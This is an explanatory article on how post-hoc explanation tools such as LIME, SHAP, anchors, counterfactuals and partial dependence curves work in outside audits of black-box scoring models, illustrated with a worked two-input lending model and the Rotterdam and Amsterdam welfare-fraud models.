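# Post-hoc explanation tools in audits of black-box AI systems: what they can and cannot establish

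## What does it mean to audit a model from the outside?

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use statistical models to estimate how likely an applicant is to default, a candidate to do well in a job, or a patient to die. Machine learning software builds these models by fitting them to records of past cases, and the result is often too complex for a person to read. Its owner may also keep it secret. Post-hoc explanation tools, such as the widely used LIME and SHAP, are meant to work around both obstacles. They submit inputs to the finished model, compare the outputs and produce a simpler account of the model's behaviour, such as a list of the inputs that counted most towards one decision. Because the tools can do this without access to the model's internals, researchers have proposed them for meeting legal demands for transparency and for auditing models that stay closed.

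### The model as a function, the audit as a test

Mathematically, a model is a function f that turns a set of inputs x into an output f(x), which is either a score or a decision based on a score. Suppose a lender considers only whether an applicant's income is high (I = 1) or low (I = 0) and whether their debts are high (D = 1) or low (D = 0). The model f(I, D) returns a score, and the lender refuses anyone whose score falls below a cut-off.

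This model has only four kinds of applicant, so an outsider could learn everything f does by submitting all four and reading the scores. Real models have far too many input combinations for that. The journalists Braun, Constantaras and colleagues report in *Suspicion Machines Methodology* that between 2017 and 2021 the city of Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients by suspected fraud with a model that took 315 inputs. Even if every input were yes or no, there would be more than 10^94 combinations. An auditor can try very few of them and so needs a method for generalising from those few, such as an explanation tool.

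In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) define an audit as an independent assessment of a specific target against stated expectations, for the purpose of accountability. Independent means that the assessor is operationally separate from the team that built the system, so a different department of the same company can qualify. Most of the audits covered in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of whole AI systems, had no fully external auditor.

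Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, express the "stated expectation" as a quantity g(f), which is zero or less when the model f meets a requirement and above zero when it does not. If a lender must approve two groups at rates no more than five percentage points apart, g(f) is the gap between the two approval rates minus 0.05. The auditor gathers evidence, usually pairs of inputs and outputs, and decides whether g(f) ≤ 0.

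This makes the audit a statistical hypothesis test, which must start from a presumption. If the auditor presumes compliance, the lender gains by disclosing as little as possible, since missing evidence leaves the presumption in place. Presuming non-compliance means the lender has to supply the evidence. The rules for New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, require "statistically significant" results but do not specify the presumption. As Cen and Alur note, a test can reject its starting presumption with statistical significance but can never confirm it. So if the auditor presumes compliance, no amount of data on a fair hiring tool would properly produce the result that the rules require.

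### What the auditor can reach

Audits differ greatly in what the auditor can examine. In the most limited case, the auditor sees only the system's outputs. For example, they might submit an application and read back "approved" or "refused", much as anyone can type a question into ChatGPT and read the reply. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this black-box access as the norm for most current third-party evaluations.

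At the next level of access, the auditor also receives probabilities. For a language model, these are the probabilities of each possible next word before one appears in the reply. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) classes this as grey-box access, meaning limited access to the system's inner workings. For a scoring model, the distinction between black-box and grey-box access nearly disappears, because the score is the output. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to audit 32 models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. Each query returned log-odds, a rescaled probability, but this was still black-box access in the ordinary sense.

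White-box access also gives the auditor the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so the auditor can follow the computation itself. In a side experiment, Liu and Yang loaded the weights of two neural networks into their auditor's calculation tool.

Training data and documentation are outside the model, and Casper and colleagues call access to them "outside-the-box". In Rotterdam, journalists got unusually full access. After freedom-of-information requests and nearly two years of effort, Braun and colleagues had the source code, the technical documentation and the model file. The city refused to release the training data and sent charts of each variable instead, but it mistakenly left real rows of the data in the code behind the charts, so the journalists got those too.

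Papers define the access labels differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean access to logs, prompts and deployment settings but not to any of the model's internals, which is nearly the reverse of how Casper and colleagues use the term. Readers of an audit should therefore check what the auditor had access to.

### Why queries are the minimum

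Cen and Alur ask which of these materials an auditor needs. They compare four things a company might give access to: the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its architecture and how its parts connect, without the weights), and the trained model.

None of the first three determines which model results. The same training data can produce many models, depending on the settings and the starting values of the weights, and those models may differ in accuracy, in fairness and in how they handle unusual cases. The same is true of a training procedure or a skeleton. An auditor can still use these materials to spot possible problems. Around 2017 one part of Facebook's News Feed algorithm gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes, which unintentionally amplified emotional content, and Cen and Alur suggest that an early audit of the training procedure might have pushed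 the company to justify or drop that choice. But such a warning does not establish how a particular f treats a particular applicant. For that the auditor needs access to the trained model, and the weakest form of such access is the ability to query it. Cen and Alur therefore conclude that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit.

They also list some practical advantages of auditing from the outside. The auditor can query the model without exposing trade secrets and can test cases that have not yet arisen, even before launch. The same test still works after the developer changes the architecture, as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same form. Querying a model repeatedly takes little effort, whereas testing a human hiring panel the same way would take a great deal of everyone's time, and the panel could misreport its preferences.

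The comparison with the hiring panel seems the weakest part of the case. Cen and Alur write that black-box results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this holds only if the auditor queries the same copy that customers use. They list how to ensure this as an open question. They also don't claim that the minimum is always enough. Queries cannot reveal what the developers intended, which much of US law takes into account, and Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need white-box and outside-the-box access as well.

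### Kinds of explanation

A separate method produces a post-hoc explanation after training, leaving f unchanged. An interpretable model does not need one, because a person can read the model itself. If the lender's entire model were the rule "refuse anyone with low income and high debt", publishing the rule would explain every decision. Lighthouse Reports, the newsroom behind the Rotterdam investigation, describes a larger interpretable model that Amsterdam built to select welfare applications for investigation. It was an explainable boosting machine with 15 inputs. This type of model adds up a separate contribution from each input (and sometimes from pairs of inputs), so people can plot the contributions and inspect them.

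Most post-hoc explanations are local, meaning that they concern one decision. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) gives two typical explanations for a refused loan applicant. The first, that his low income was relevant to the refusal, is a feature attribution. LIME and SHAP express feature attributions as numbers; for the two-input lender, SHAP would divide the score between I and D. The second, that he would have received the loan if his income had been 10,000 euros higher, is a counterfactual explanation. An auditor cannot learn from either one how the lender treats other applicants.

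A global explanation covers the whole model. Bordt and colleagues said that the tools are usually local because they saw no general way to summarise everything a black-box model does. That now looks somewhat too pessimistic for models of moderate size. In Liu and Yang's experiment, the auditor wrote a formula for each 25-input stroke model, and the formulas closely matched the models' outputs. However, the formulas were long, with a median of 128 terms.

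It also matters who runs the tool. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) set the basic requirement that an explanation depend on the decision function f and the case in question, so the developer cannot simply invent one. An auditor who computes an explanation from her own queries knows where it came from, and she chooses the method, its settings and the comparison data. If the company hands her a finished explanation, the company has made those choices. To check that the explanation depends on f at all, she must be able to query f, and Bordt and colleagues point out that she could then test f directly.

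### The refused loan

The difference between computing an explanation and receiving one would matter less if both sides wanted the same thing. Bordt and colleagues call a setting cooperative when the parties share a goal, as when a company that builds software for detecting skin cancer works with the doctors who will use it. The company wants the explanation to be as helpful as possible, because a misleading one would damage its product.

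Suppose a bank refuses a loan and the customer, who suspects discrimination, wants an explanation in order to contest the decision. The bank has reason to prefer an explanation that leaves nothing to contest, which makes the setting adversarial. The bank doesn't need to lie, because several reasonable methods may give different answers about the same refusal and it can pick the one that suits it. Whether a setting is adversarial or cooperative depends on the incentives, so the same bank using the same tool to find errors in its own model would be in a cooperative setting.

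In practice, auditors may get only partial access to a system. When Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for documents, code and data on its welfare model, the city complied immediately. But data protection law prevented it from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed the tests, and the city ran them and returned the totals. The journalists saw no sign that the numbers had been altered, but they acknowledge that they had to take them partly on trust. The city also could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

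### Four claims an audit may test

*Auditing of AI* (2024), a review of the field, repeats an older division of audits into those that examine a system's rationale, its code or its effects. For an auditor outside the company, it seems more useful to sort audits by the claim being tested, because different claims require different evidence.

Some claims are only about what the model f computes, for example that high debt lowers the lender's score whatever the applicant's income. The auditor can settle such a claim for the cases she tries by querying the model, without information about real borrowers.

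Testing a claim that the model does not use a forbidden input, such as gender, requires a more specific experiment. In Rotterdam, Braun and colleagues made two copies of the training data, set everyone to "man" in one and to "woman" in the other, and scored every person twice. Any difference between a person's two scores comes only from the gender input. Comparing the actual men with the actual women would have mixed the effect of gender with that of anything correlated with it in the data, such as age. However, the experiment does not change proxies, which are inputs that carry information about another input, so it misses their effects. The journalists regarded the Rotterdam model's language variables as its strongest proxy for ethnicity.

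So a model can pass the test for forbidden inputs while its outcomes still differ between groups. The lender's f takes only income and debt. If one ethnic group more often has low incomes, its members may still face more refusals. Amsterdam's model had no input for gender, ethnicity or any other legally protected characteristic, and Lighthouse Reports obtained these figures for its first version:

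| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | What the auditor needs besides the model's decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged for investigation | 34.6% | 53.0% | Nationality |
| Share flagged among those who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | Nationality and the true outcome |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | Nationality and the true outcome |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on two of these measures, and Dutch applicants fared worse on the last. Lighthouse Reports adds that such conflicts are mathematically unavoidable when the true rate of problems differs between groups. An auditor therefore cannot test the claim that "outcomes do not differ between groups" until somebody chooses a measure. That choice also determines whether the auditor needs records of what turned out to be true.

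An explanation may describe the model f accurately even when the model's patterns don't hold in the world. Bordt and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic model whose explanation points to age as the cause of a disease when the real cause is smoking, which nobody recorded.

Liu and Yang measured how wide this gap can be. Their auditor's formulas reproduced about 98% of the variation in the stroke models' outputs. The auditor also listed 601 relationships in the unaltered models that would be unexpected given medical knowledge, and the researchers checked each one against data from patients who joined the trial later. Only 11% held up, compared with 6% for randomly drawn pairs of inputs. Some of the failures may be real effects too weak to show up clearly in about 7,600 patients, so 11% is probably an underestimate. Still, a faithful description of a model was a poor guide to which of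 its surprising patterns were true of patients. The Rotterdam journalists could not make this kind of check. They could show that women received higher risk scores than men, but they had no data on whether investigators found fraud among women more often. For the lender, the check would require repayment records, which queries to f cannot supply.

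## How do the tools explain a single decision?

The best-known tools for explaining a single decision are LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactual explanations. They differ in which altered versions of the case they submit to the model and in what they compute from the outputs. Both differences are easiest to see in a model small enough to work through by hand.

Suppose the lender with two yes-or-no inputs computes its score as

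f(I, D) = 40 + 20I − 10D − 20ID

and approves anyone who scores 35 or more. The last term is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the other. It applies only to people with both high income and high debts, and it cancels the whole benefit of the high income. Suppose also that half of all applicants have high incomes, half have high debts, and the two are independent, so that each kind of applicant makes up a quarter of the total.

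| Income | Debts | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (I = 0) | Low (D = 0) | 40 | Approved |
| High (I = 1) | Low (D = 0) | 60 | Approved |
| Low (I = 0) | High (D = 1) | 30 | Refused |
| High (I = 1) | High (D = 1) | 30 | Refused |

The average score is 40. The applicant in question has a high income and high debts, scores 30 and is refused.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. The idea is that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still be roughly linear around one case, much as a curve looks straight from close up. LIME works as follows:

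1. It describes the case as a list of yes-or-no components that a person can read, such as whether a word appears in a text.
2. It makes altered copies of the case by switching random components off.
3. It queries the model on every copy.
4. It gives each copy a weight π that shrinks with its distance from the original case.
5. It fits a linear model g to the outputs by minimising the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))², with only a few components allowed in g.

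LIME explains a decision with the coefficients of g, the simple model it fits around that decision. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a model that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of posts it had not seen before. According to the explanation for one post, the model relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. An auditor could not have found this fault from the accuracy figure alone. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

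*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the standard software handles data in tables, such as loan applications. The software divides each numerical input into four ranges with equal shares of the training data. To make an altered copy, it picks a range at random for each input, then draws a value from within that range. An input's component is "on" if its value in the copy falls in the same range as in the original case. Because the software draws each input separately, some copies may combine values that never occur together in real applicants.

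The lender has only four possible cases, so a simplified LIME can use all of them with equal weights. The best-fitting linear model is

g(I, D) = 45 + 10I − 20D.

The slope for income is +10 because high income adds 20 points for people with low debts and nothing for people with high debts, and the fit averages the two. Likewise, the slope for debts is −20 because high debts subtract 10 points at low income and 30 at high income.

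This surrogate accounts for 83% of the variation in the lender's scores, but it is five points off in every case. It gives the refused applicant a score of exactly 35, which would mean approval. So despite its fairly good overall fidelity, it is wrong about the decision it was built to explain.

Weighting cases by their closeness to the applicant helps. Suppose a case that differs from the applicant in one input gets a quarter of the weight of the applicant's own case, and a case that differs in both gets a sixteenth. The slopes become +4 and −26, and the surrogate now gives the applicant a score of 30.8, which is a refusal. As the weights of the other cases shrink further, the slopes approach 0 and −30, the effects of changing one input at a time for this applicant.

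The auditor therefore has to choose how quickly the weights fall with distance, and no setting is neutral. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that under some settings an input's coefficient can cancel out to zero. She also has to choose the components, how many of them the explanation may include, and how to make the altered copies. Some choices rule out a good explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues note that no list of image patches can explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone covers the whole image. They suggest measuring how well g matches f on the altered copies and reporting the result to the user, and an auditor has good reason to insist on this.

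The tool queries the model once for each altered copy. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies in their timing example, which took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) with 1,000 trees. The process may be slower for an auditor who has to go through a company's interface. Explaining 200 refusals with 5,000 copies each would take a million queries.

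### SHAP

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing what people earn together, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. Suppose three men take a quiz and are paid, as a team, $1 for each question that their best scorer gets right. They get 5, 4 and 0 questions right, so they receive $5. To calculate each man's share, we imagine the men joining the team one at a time and credit each with the amount by which his arrival raises the payment. We then average each man's credit over all possible orders of arrival, which gives the men $3, $2 and $0.

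Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this to models by treating the inputs as the players and the score as the payment. They also gave the quiz story to 52 people recruited online, who divided the payment in ways that agreed much better with SHAP than with the rival methods tested. This is some evidence that SHAP matches intuitions about fair sharing, but it does not show that people can use SHAP to predict what a model will do.

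To apply the idea, the auditor needs a value function v(S), which gives the expected score when only the inputs in the set S are known. The usual way to compute it is to hold those inputs at the applicant's values, fill in the others from a baseline distribution, and average the model's scores. With the lender's own applicants as the baseline:

- v(nothing known) = 40, the average of all four scores.
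- v(income known) = 45, the average of 60 and 30.
- v(debts known) = 30, since both high-debt scores are 30.
- v(both known) = 30, the applicant's actual score.

For a model with M inputs, the SHAP value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

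The lender's two inputs, income and debts, can be considered in only two orders. If income comes first, it raises the expected score from 40 to 45 (+5), and the debts then lower it to 30 (−15). If the debts come first, they lower the score from 40 to 30 (−10), and income then changes nothing. Averaging the two orders gives **+2.5 for income and −12.5 for debts**. These sum to −10, the difference between the applicant's score of 30 and the average of 40.

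Lundberg and Lee prove that, once v is fixed, this is the only additive attribution with three properties. The baseline average plus the attributions must equal the score, and absent inputs must get zero. The third property is consistency: if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, its attribution must not fall.

The theorem does not specify which v to use. Another version of v fills in the unknown inputs only from people who resemble the applicant in the known ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two versions agree in general only when the inputs are independent, as the lender's are. The auditor must also choose the baseline distribution. Using a population with fewer indebted people would change the average score, and therefore the SHAP values for the same refusal.

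The exact calculation needs v for every set of inputs, and there are 2^M of them. That is four for the lender, but over 33 million for a model with 25 inputs. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP method samples some of the sets and fits a weighted linear regression to their values. A set of size |S| gets the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ],

where C(M, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. With ten inputs, a set containing one input gets 70 times the weight of a set containing five. The regression must also reproduce the baseline average and the applicant's score exactly. For the lender, this means finding two numbers that sum to −10 and lie as close as possible to +5 (income alone) and −10 (debts alone). Those targets sum to −5, so the regression takes 2.5 off each and arrives at the same +2.5 and −12.5.

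Kernel SHAP is closely related to LIME. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han et al., 2022) shows that Kernel SHAP, like other common methods, can be treated as fitting a simple function to the model's outputs. The methods differ mainly in how they alter the case and weight the results.

The number of queries is roughly the number of sampled sets times the number of baseline cases used to fill in the unknown inputs. For example, 2,000 sets with 100 baseline cases each would take 200,000 queries for one decision. With a single baseline case it would take 2,000, but the explanation would then compare the applicant with that one case. An auditor does not have to fix the number of sets in advance. *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package for SHAP, describes a method that keeps adding sets until the estimated variation in SHAP values from one sample of sets to another is small enough.

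### Anchors

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018), a later paper by the three researchers who developed LIME, points out that people who read LIME's coefficients for one case cannot tell which other cases those coefficients apply to. Its example is a model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. LIME may find that "not" counts as positive in a review that calls a film "not bad", and a reader could wrongly expect it to count as positive in a review that calls a film "not good".

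An anchor is a rule that is sufficient, or nearly so, for the decision, such as "if the review contains 'not' and 'bad', the model labels it positive". Two quantities describe a rule:

- **Precision** is the probability that the model makes the same decision on a randomly altered case that still satisfies the rule.
- **Coverage** is the share of all cases that satisfy the rule.

The method looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision reaches a threshold, usually 0.95.

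For the refused applicant, the rule "high income" has a precision of only 0.5, because the lender approves high earners with low debts. The lender refuses everyone with high debts, so the rule "high debts" has a precision of 1 and is the anchor. Its coverage is 0.5. The anchor seems the most useful of the three explanations so far, because it shows that income doesn't affect the decision for anyone with high debts. However, it describes only the decision, not the score.

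When a model has many inputs, the method cannot test every rule. It starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most promising rules at each step. To limit the number of queries, it spends most of them on the rules that are hardest to tell apart, using a technique developed for choosing the best of several slot machines.

The number of queries varies from case to case. If the model makes the same decision every time, 59 queries are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that a single rule has a precision of at least 0.95, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. But the search has to compare many rules. Alibi's *Anchors*, the documentation for an open-source version of the method, gives a default of 100 queries per batch. With 25 inputs, one batch for each single-condition rule comes to 2,500 queries before the search tries any pair of conditions.

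The auditor chooses the precision threshold, the confidence level, the ranges used to group numerical inputs, and the source of the altered cases. For tabular data, Alibi's software draws the altered cases from a representative set of training data. An auditor with only black-box access does not have this data and would need to find or construct a substitute. SHAP's baseline distribution and LIME's ranges raise the same problem.

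Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on models that predict whether loans on the Lending Club website will go bad. One anchor was that a credit score of 649 or below meant a bad loan. They simulated a user who applies each explanation to new cases. On the lending data, this user predicted correctly 97% to 99.7% of the time with anchors and 77% to 80% with LIME. The comparison is somewhat unfair to LIME, since the user applied its explanations to every case, however different from the one explained. When the researchers tuned a cut-off for applying LIME's explanations so that they were as precise as anchors, neither method consistently covered more cases.

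Anchors can also apply to very few cases. For a neural network that predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again, the average anchor applied to 1.1% of people. Broad anchors are especially hard to find for cases close to the decision boundary. In one example, a model gave a man a 57% probability of earning over $50,000 a year, and the anchor needed nine conditions, including his age range, race, sex and occupation. An auditor can learn little from such a rule except that the case was borderline.

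### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a kind of explanation that leaves the rest of the model aside and describes the smallest change that would have produced a different result. If x is the original case and y′ the desired score, their method looks for a new case x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

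The first term penalises missing the desired score, and the second penalises distance from the original case. The method raises λ step by step until the new case's score is close enough to y′.

For the lender, three changes are possible. Lowering the applicant's income leaves the score at 30, removing the debts raises it to 60, and doing both raises it to 40. Removing the debts is the smallest change that leads to approval, so the counterfactual explanation is "If your debts had been low, you would have received the loan."

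The formula needs one adjustment to produce this answer, because it measures the distance from an exact score, while the lender approves any score of 35 or more. With y′ = 35, leaving the applicant unchanged would miss the target by 5 points and removing the debts would overshoot it by 25, so the formula would rank no change above removing the debts. The auditor should instead look for the nearest case that scores at least 35.

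The most important choice is the distance d. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all inputs, after dividing each by the input's median absolute deviation, which measures how far people typically are from the middle value. This distance makes inputs on different scales comparable and favours explanations that change only a few inputs. However, if more than half of people have the same answer for a yes-or-no input, its median absolute deviation is zero and the division is impossible.

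Their example shows how much the choice of distance can matter. They trained a neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grade average and entrance exam score, then asked what changes would have given each student an average prediction. One student with an above-average prediction had a grade average of 3.1 and an exam score of 39. With ordinary squared distance, the counterfactual lowered the grade average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. With the suggested distance, the grade average stayed the same and the exam score fell to 34. For another student, squared distance produced an impossible grade average of −1.6. In the lender's case, however, the choice of distance can't change the main message, because the lender approves nobody with high debts.

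For the Black students in the example, the counterfactuals also changed race to white. Wachter and colleagues regard this as evidence that the model's treatment of those students depended on race. They warn that a counterfactual which leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it shows only one of the ways to change the decision.

A decision may also have several equally good counterfactuals. Günther and colleagues note that anchors, like counterfactuals, are not always unique, whereas SHAP gives a single answer once its settings are fixed. Wachter and colleagues suggest providing several counterfactuals. They also acknowledge that their method ignores how inputs affect one another in the world. For example, if the applicant cleared his debts by selling the business that provides his income, he would score 40 instead of 60, although the lender would still approve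 him.

"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box", by Wachter and colleagues, searches for counterfactuals with an optimiser that uses gradients, the rates at which the score changes as each input changes. Despite the paper's title, computing gradients exactly requires white-box access. An auditor limited to queries can estimate them by changing one input slightly at a time. For a model with 25 inputs, this takes 26 queries per step and perhaps several thousand for a full search. Estimating gradients this way fails for models built from decision trees, whose scores stay flat and then jump. If the inputs are yes-or-no, the auditor can instead try all 25 single changes and then all 300 pairs.

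### Slopes, SHAP values and direct queries

The lender's income input has now received a slope of +10 and a SHAP value of +2.5. Neither is a miscalculation, because they measure different things. An auditor can also change one of the applicant's inputs and see what happens, which gives a third pair of numbers:

| Method | Income | Debts | What the number measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear fit with equal weights | +10 | −20 | Effect of going from low to high, averaged over all four kinds of applicant |
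| SHAP | +2.5 | −12.5 | Share of the gap between this applicant's score and the average |
| Direct query | 0 | −30 | Effect of going from low to high for this applicant, with the other input unchanged |

The applicant would still have scored 30 if his income had been low, so income made no difference to his score, even though both the slope and the SHAP value are positive. The SHAP value is positive only because of the order in which income comes first. In that order his debts are still unknown and a high income raises the score on average, but once his debts are known, his high income adds nothing.

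Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) warn in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a positive attribution does not, in general, mean that raising the input will raise the output. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that his income counted 2.5 points in his favour. This would be correct as a statement about shares of the gap, but he would probably take it to mean that he would have scored lower with less income, which is false. If he wants to know how a lower income would have changed his score, the model can be queried once more with that income.

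The explanations also differ in whether anyone can test them on other cases. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) defines a local explanation as a region around the case together with a simple model that should match f inside that region. Anchors fit this definition directly, and LIME fits it approximately. An auditor can draw new cases from the region and count how often the simple model disagrees with f. SHAP does not fit, because its values come with no region and no prediction for other applicants. The auditor can check that +2.5 and −12.5 add up to the right total, and she can recompute them with enough queries, but she cannot test them against the lender's decision on the next applicant.

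### Where the methods are provably right

For some simple models, researchers have proved that the explanations recover what the model does. Suppose the lender drops the interaction and uses f(I, D) = 40 + 20I − 10D. A linear surrogate can now match the model exactly, so the simplified LIME returns slopes of +20 and −10 no matter how the auditor weights the cases.

The guarantee for the standard software is slightly weaker, because the software works with ranges instead of raw values. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that when the model is linear, LIME's coefficient for each input is proportional to the model's own coefficient, given enough altered copies. For text, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that under default settings, LIME's coefficient is about 1.36 times the product of the model's coefficient and the word's value in the document.

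A LIME coefficient can also have the opposite sign from the model's own coefficient. LIME's component for income records whether income is in the same range as this applicant's. If a lender's model gives higher scores to higher incomes, its income coefficient is positive, but LIME's is negative for an applicant in the lowest range.

Garreau and von Luxburg also prove that inputs the model never uses get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise. But a coefficient of zero doesn't prove that the model never uses the input. With very narrow weights, the original lender's coefficient for income goes to zero for the refused applicant, even though the lender uses income for people with low debts.

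On a linear model with independent inputs, the SHAP value of an input is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. For the lender without the interaction, that is 20 × (1 − 0.5) = +10 for income and −10 × (1 − 0.5) = −5 for debts. Even in this simplest case, SHAP values are not slopes, because an applicant with exactly average income would get a SHAP value of zero for income, however steeply the score rose with it.

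SHAP's guarantee extends to additive models, which add up a separate curve for each input. Each SHAP value is then the height of that input's curve at the applicant's value, minus the curve's average height. An auditor who computes SHAP values for many applicants can therefore plot the shape of each curve, but not its overall height. *Shapley Values* (2025) shows that when v has no interactions, Kernel SHAP's estimate is exact even from a sample of sets, provided the sets are varied enough for the regression to have a single solution.

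This direct correspondence no longer holds when inputs interact. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, show that SHAP values are always sums of the model's separate components, with each interaction divided among the inputs involved. Measured from the average score of 40, the original lender's components for the refused applicant are +5 for income alone, −10 for debts alone and −5 for the interaction. SHAP gives half of the −5 to each input, so the totals are again +2.5 for income and −12.5 for debts. Anyone who sees only these two totals cannot work out the three components.

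Garreau and von Luxburg found that LIME can produce misleading artefacts on nonlinear models that divide the inputs into boxes and give each box one score, as decision trees do. Günther and colleagues describe the guarantees for simple models as reassuring sanity checks that don't cover the complex models that people most need explained.

An auditor usually does not know whether a model is additive, but she can query it to look for interactions. For the lender, she needs all four combinations of high and low income and debts. High income adds 20 points when debts are low and nothing when they are high, so the two inputs interact. A model with 25 inputs has 300 pairs to test. At four queries each, that is at most 1,200 queries around one applicant, far fewer than the 200,000 in the SHAP example. An interaction in any pair proves that the model is not additive. If she finds none, the model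 may still not be additive, because an interaction may appear only at values she did not try.

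## How can queries reconstruct a whole model?

Comparing a lending model's outputs for pairs of inputs similar to one applicant's shows how it treats people like him. To describe the whole model, an auditor has to query it on a sample that resembles everyone it will score, then summarize thousands of outputs. She can do this one variable at a time, with a curve or a number for each, or fit a simpler model to all the outputs at once.

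### Curves for one input

A partial dependence curve, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, shows how the average score changes as one input changes. The auditor takes a sample of n people, sets input j to the same value v for all of them, leaves their other inputs alone and averages the model's scores:

PDⱼ(v) = (1/n) Σ f(v, x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾),

where x₋ⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ stands for person i's other inputs. She then repeats this for other values of v.

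When all four kinds of applicant are equally common, the lender's average score is 35 at low income and, as in the SHAP example, 45 at high income, so the income curve rises by 10 points. The debt curve falls from 50 to 30.

Individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves use the same queries but plot a separate line for each person instead of averaging them. For the lender, the income line climbs from 40 to 60 for people with low debts and stays flat at 30 for people with high debts. The average rise of 10 points therefore doesn't describe anyone in the sample, and it changes with the sample's makeup. If 90% of the people had high debts, the partial dependence curve would rise by only 2 points, even with the same lending formula.

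Hansen and Loftus (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Auditing*, warn auditors about both problems. In their simulated hiring data, the chance of an interview rises with age for one gender and falls with age for the other, so a curve averaged over everyone would blend two opposite effects. They also point out that partial dependence covers only the model's own inputs and may miss discrimination through proxies. They question whether black-box audits should use any explanation method based only on inputs and outputs. This doubt goes further than their example, which covers one family of plots, and they acknowledge that ICE curves help somewhat with hidden interactions.

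### Importance and interactions

Permutation importance reduces each input to one number. The auditor shuffles the values of input j among the people in her sample and measures how much worse the model's predictions become:

PIⱼ = mean of L(y, f(x with input j shuffled)) − mean of L(y, f(x)),

where y is the true outcome and L is a measure of error, such as the squared difference. If she has no records of outcomes, she can put the model's original score in place of y. The result then measures how far the scores move, and says nothing about accuracy.

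In the lender's case, shuffling changes a person's income half the time. The average squared change in score is 100 for income and 250 for debts. If the auditor counts changed decisions instead, shuffling income changes none of them and shuffling debts changes half, because only debts affect the decision. So the claim that income doesn't matter holds for this lender's decisions but not for its scores.

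Friedman's H statistic measures how strongly two inputs interact. It compares the partial dependence on both inputs together, PDⱼₖ, with the sum of their separate curves:

H²ⱼₖ = Σ [PDⱼₖ − PDⱼ − PDₖ]² / Σ PDⱼₖ².

The auditor first shifts each PD so that its average is zero, then computes the sums over the people in the sample. H² is 0 when the joint effect is just the sum of the two separate effects. For the lender it is 100/600, or about 0.17, which is the share of the variation that the linear surrogate could not explain. Some publications give the square root instead, which is 0.41 here.

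Computing H² can take millions of queries. With a sample of 200 people, the auditor may need 200 × 200 = 40,000 queries for each pair of inputs and another 40,000 for each single-input curve. A model with 25 inputs has 300 pairs, so the total would be 13 million. If every input is yes-or-no, about 250,000 queries are enough, because each pair has only four combinations of values. Because H² is an average over the sample, an interaction that affects very few people barely raises it.

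### Surrogates and fidelity

A global surrogate is a readable model g, such as a short decision tree or a sum of curves, that the auditor fits to the outputs of f over a whole sample. She can measure its fidelity in two ways. If f returns scores, she can use

R² = 1 − Σ (f(x) − g(x))² / Σ (f(x) − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the average score. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the surrogate reproduces. If f returns decisions, she can use the agreement rate, the share of cases in which f and g decide alike.

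Both measures depend on the cases in the sample. The table compares two linear surrogates for the lender. The first is the earlier fit, which gives the four kinds of people equal weight. The second is fit to a sample in which people with high income and high debts make up only 5%, and the other three kinds share the rest equally.

| | Group is 25% of the sample | Group is 5% of the sample |
|---|---|---|
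| R² | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Agreement rate | 75% | 95% |
| Surrogate's score for the group (true score: 30) | 35.0 | 43.6 |
| Surrogate's decision for the group (true decision: refused) | Approved | Approved |

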